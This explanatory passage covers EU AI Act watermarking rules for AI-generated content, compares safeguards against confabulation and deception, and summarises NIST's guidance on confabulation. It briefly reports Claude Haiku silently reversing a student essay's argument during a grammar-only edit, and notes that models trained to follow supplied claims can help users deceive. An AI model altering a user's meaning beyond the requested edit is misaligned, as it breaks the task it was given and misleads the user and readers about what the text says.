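Anthropic introduced its watermark to comply with Article 50 of the EU's AI Act. The article requires providers, which supply AI systems, to mark generated audio, images, video and text in a form that software can detect. Deployers, which use the systems, must label deepfakes. They must also label published text that is AI-generated or manipulated and informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

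These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. An amendment published in July gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking, as the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains. That deadline has also passed. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Faegre Drinker (2026), another law firm. By early December, Anthropic listed watermark support for models as old as Claude Opus 3, though certain settings can make the mark unreliable on some older models.

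A voluntary code of practice, published on 10 June 2026, sets out how to comply. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of national representatives, accept the code as a way to demonstrate compliance, and companies that don't sign must show that their own measures are adequate. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) describes its main requirements:

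- Providers must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words.
- Most other content needs at least two kinds of machine-readable mark, and any metadata must carry a digital signature.
- Providers must offer a way to detect their marks, normally free of charge.
- By 2 February 2027, watermark detectors must work together, so that a person doesn't have to try each company's tool in turn.
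- Deployers may use a standard EU icon or an equivalent label.

The length limit makes technical sense, but it excludes much of the text people use to deceive. The false tweets that GPT-3 wrote for Spitale and colleagues would be well below the limit, as would many product reviews and survey answers. The models' replies in the 2026 persuasion experiments were longer, averaging about twice the limit.

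The exception for reviewed text is weak because, as with medical notes and police reports, a person can approve a text without checking it properly. Under the code, a publisher must name whoever holds editorial responsibility and document how it organises reviews, but it need not record each review. An article with an invented quotation could therefore appear without a label if an editor read it and missed the error. The article might still carry the provider's watermark, but readers wouldn't see it.

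On 20 July, the Commission approved the content of more detailed guidelines. They apply formally only after it adopts them in all the EU's languages, according to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026). William Fry's *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published* reports that the guidelines exempt grammar correction and translation from marking, but require it for summaries and for paraphrases that change a text's meaning, style or structure.

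That distinction depends on grammar corrections leaving the meaning unchanged. When a user asked Claude Haiku to edit a student's essay for grammar, which is the exempt kind of edit, the model reversed the essay's reason for opposing self-driving cars. A watermark probably wouldn't help, because a light edit changes too few words to carry one reliably.

### How the safeguards compare

| Safeguard | Factual error | Silent alteration | Deliberate deception |
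|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention | Reduces it if the model can judge its own confidence | Helps little, except where the model can leave a gap | No effect, since the user wants the falsehood |
| Semantic entropy | Catches guesses but misses consistent errors | May catch details that vary between drafts, but not errors in the source | No effect |
| Precise Information Control | Helps only if the supplied claims are true | Reduces additions and omissions, but does not eliminate them | Can make it easier |
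| Watermarks and signed data | No effect | A signature can reveal changes made after signing | Can reveal a model's involvement if the mark survives and someone checks |

Each safeguard can catch some of the errors that others miss. An AI scribe could restrict its summary to claims from the transcript, flag any that vary between drafts, and leave blanks for the doctor to fill in. Its notes would still repeat errors from the microphone or the transcript, so the doctor would still need to review them, and the recording would need to be kept.

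Safeguards against deception are harder to combine. A truthful model could refuse to write about Oscar Wilde's discovery of quantum mechanics, but training it to follow supplied claims strictly would make it less likely to refuse. Developers have to decide whether refusing false claims or following supplied ones matters more for each product. A hospital's staff-only letter-writing tool needs less protection against deceptive users than a public chatbot.

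### Official guidance on confabulation

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines "confabulation" as "the production of confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead users. The definition appears in its *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use generative AI. The term also covers output that departs from the prompt or contradicts the model's earlier output, so it includes faithfulness errors as well as factual ones.

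NIST treats confabulation as a natural result of how generative AI models work, and lists it among 12 risks that they create or make worse. One of its examples is a false summary of a patient's information that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis or treatment. NIST is most concerned about people relying on false output for important decisions.

Most of the recommended measures involve testing. Organisations should compare a system's output with known correct answers and check the sources and citations it gives both before release and during use. They should also not judge a system from a few anecdotes or narrow tests. By that standard, Supply Ontario's two recordings per product would be a weak basis for approval.

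The profile does not set a maximum error rate or prescribe a way to count errors. Having no maximum lets it cover very different uses, since an error rate that is tolerable in a list of story ideas would be dangerous in a list of medications. But without a standard way to count errors, two suppliers could both follow the guidance and report figures that are not comparable, as when some studies of AI scribes reported hallucinations per sentence and others reported errors per note.
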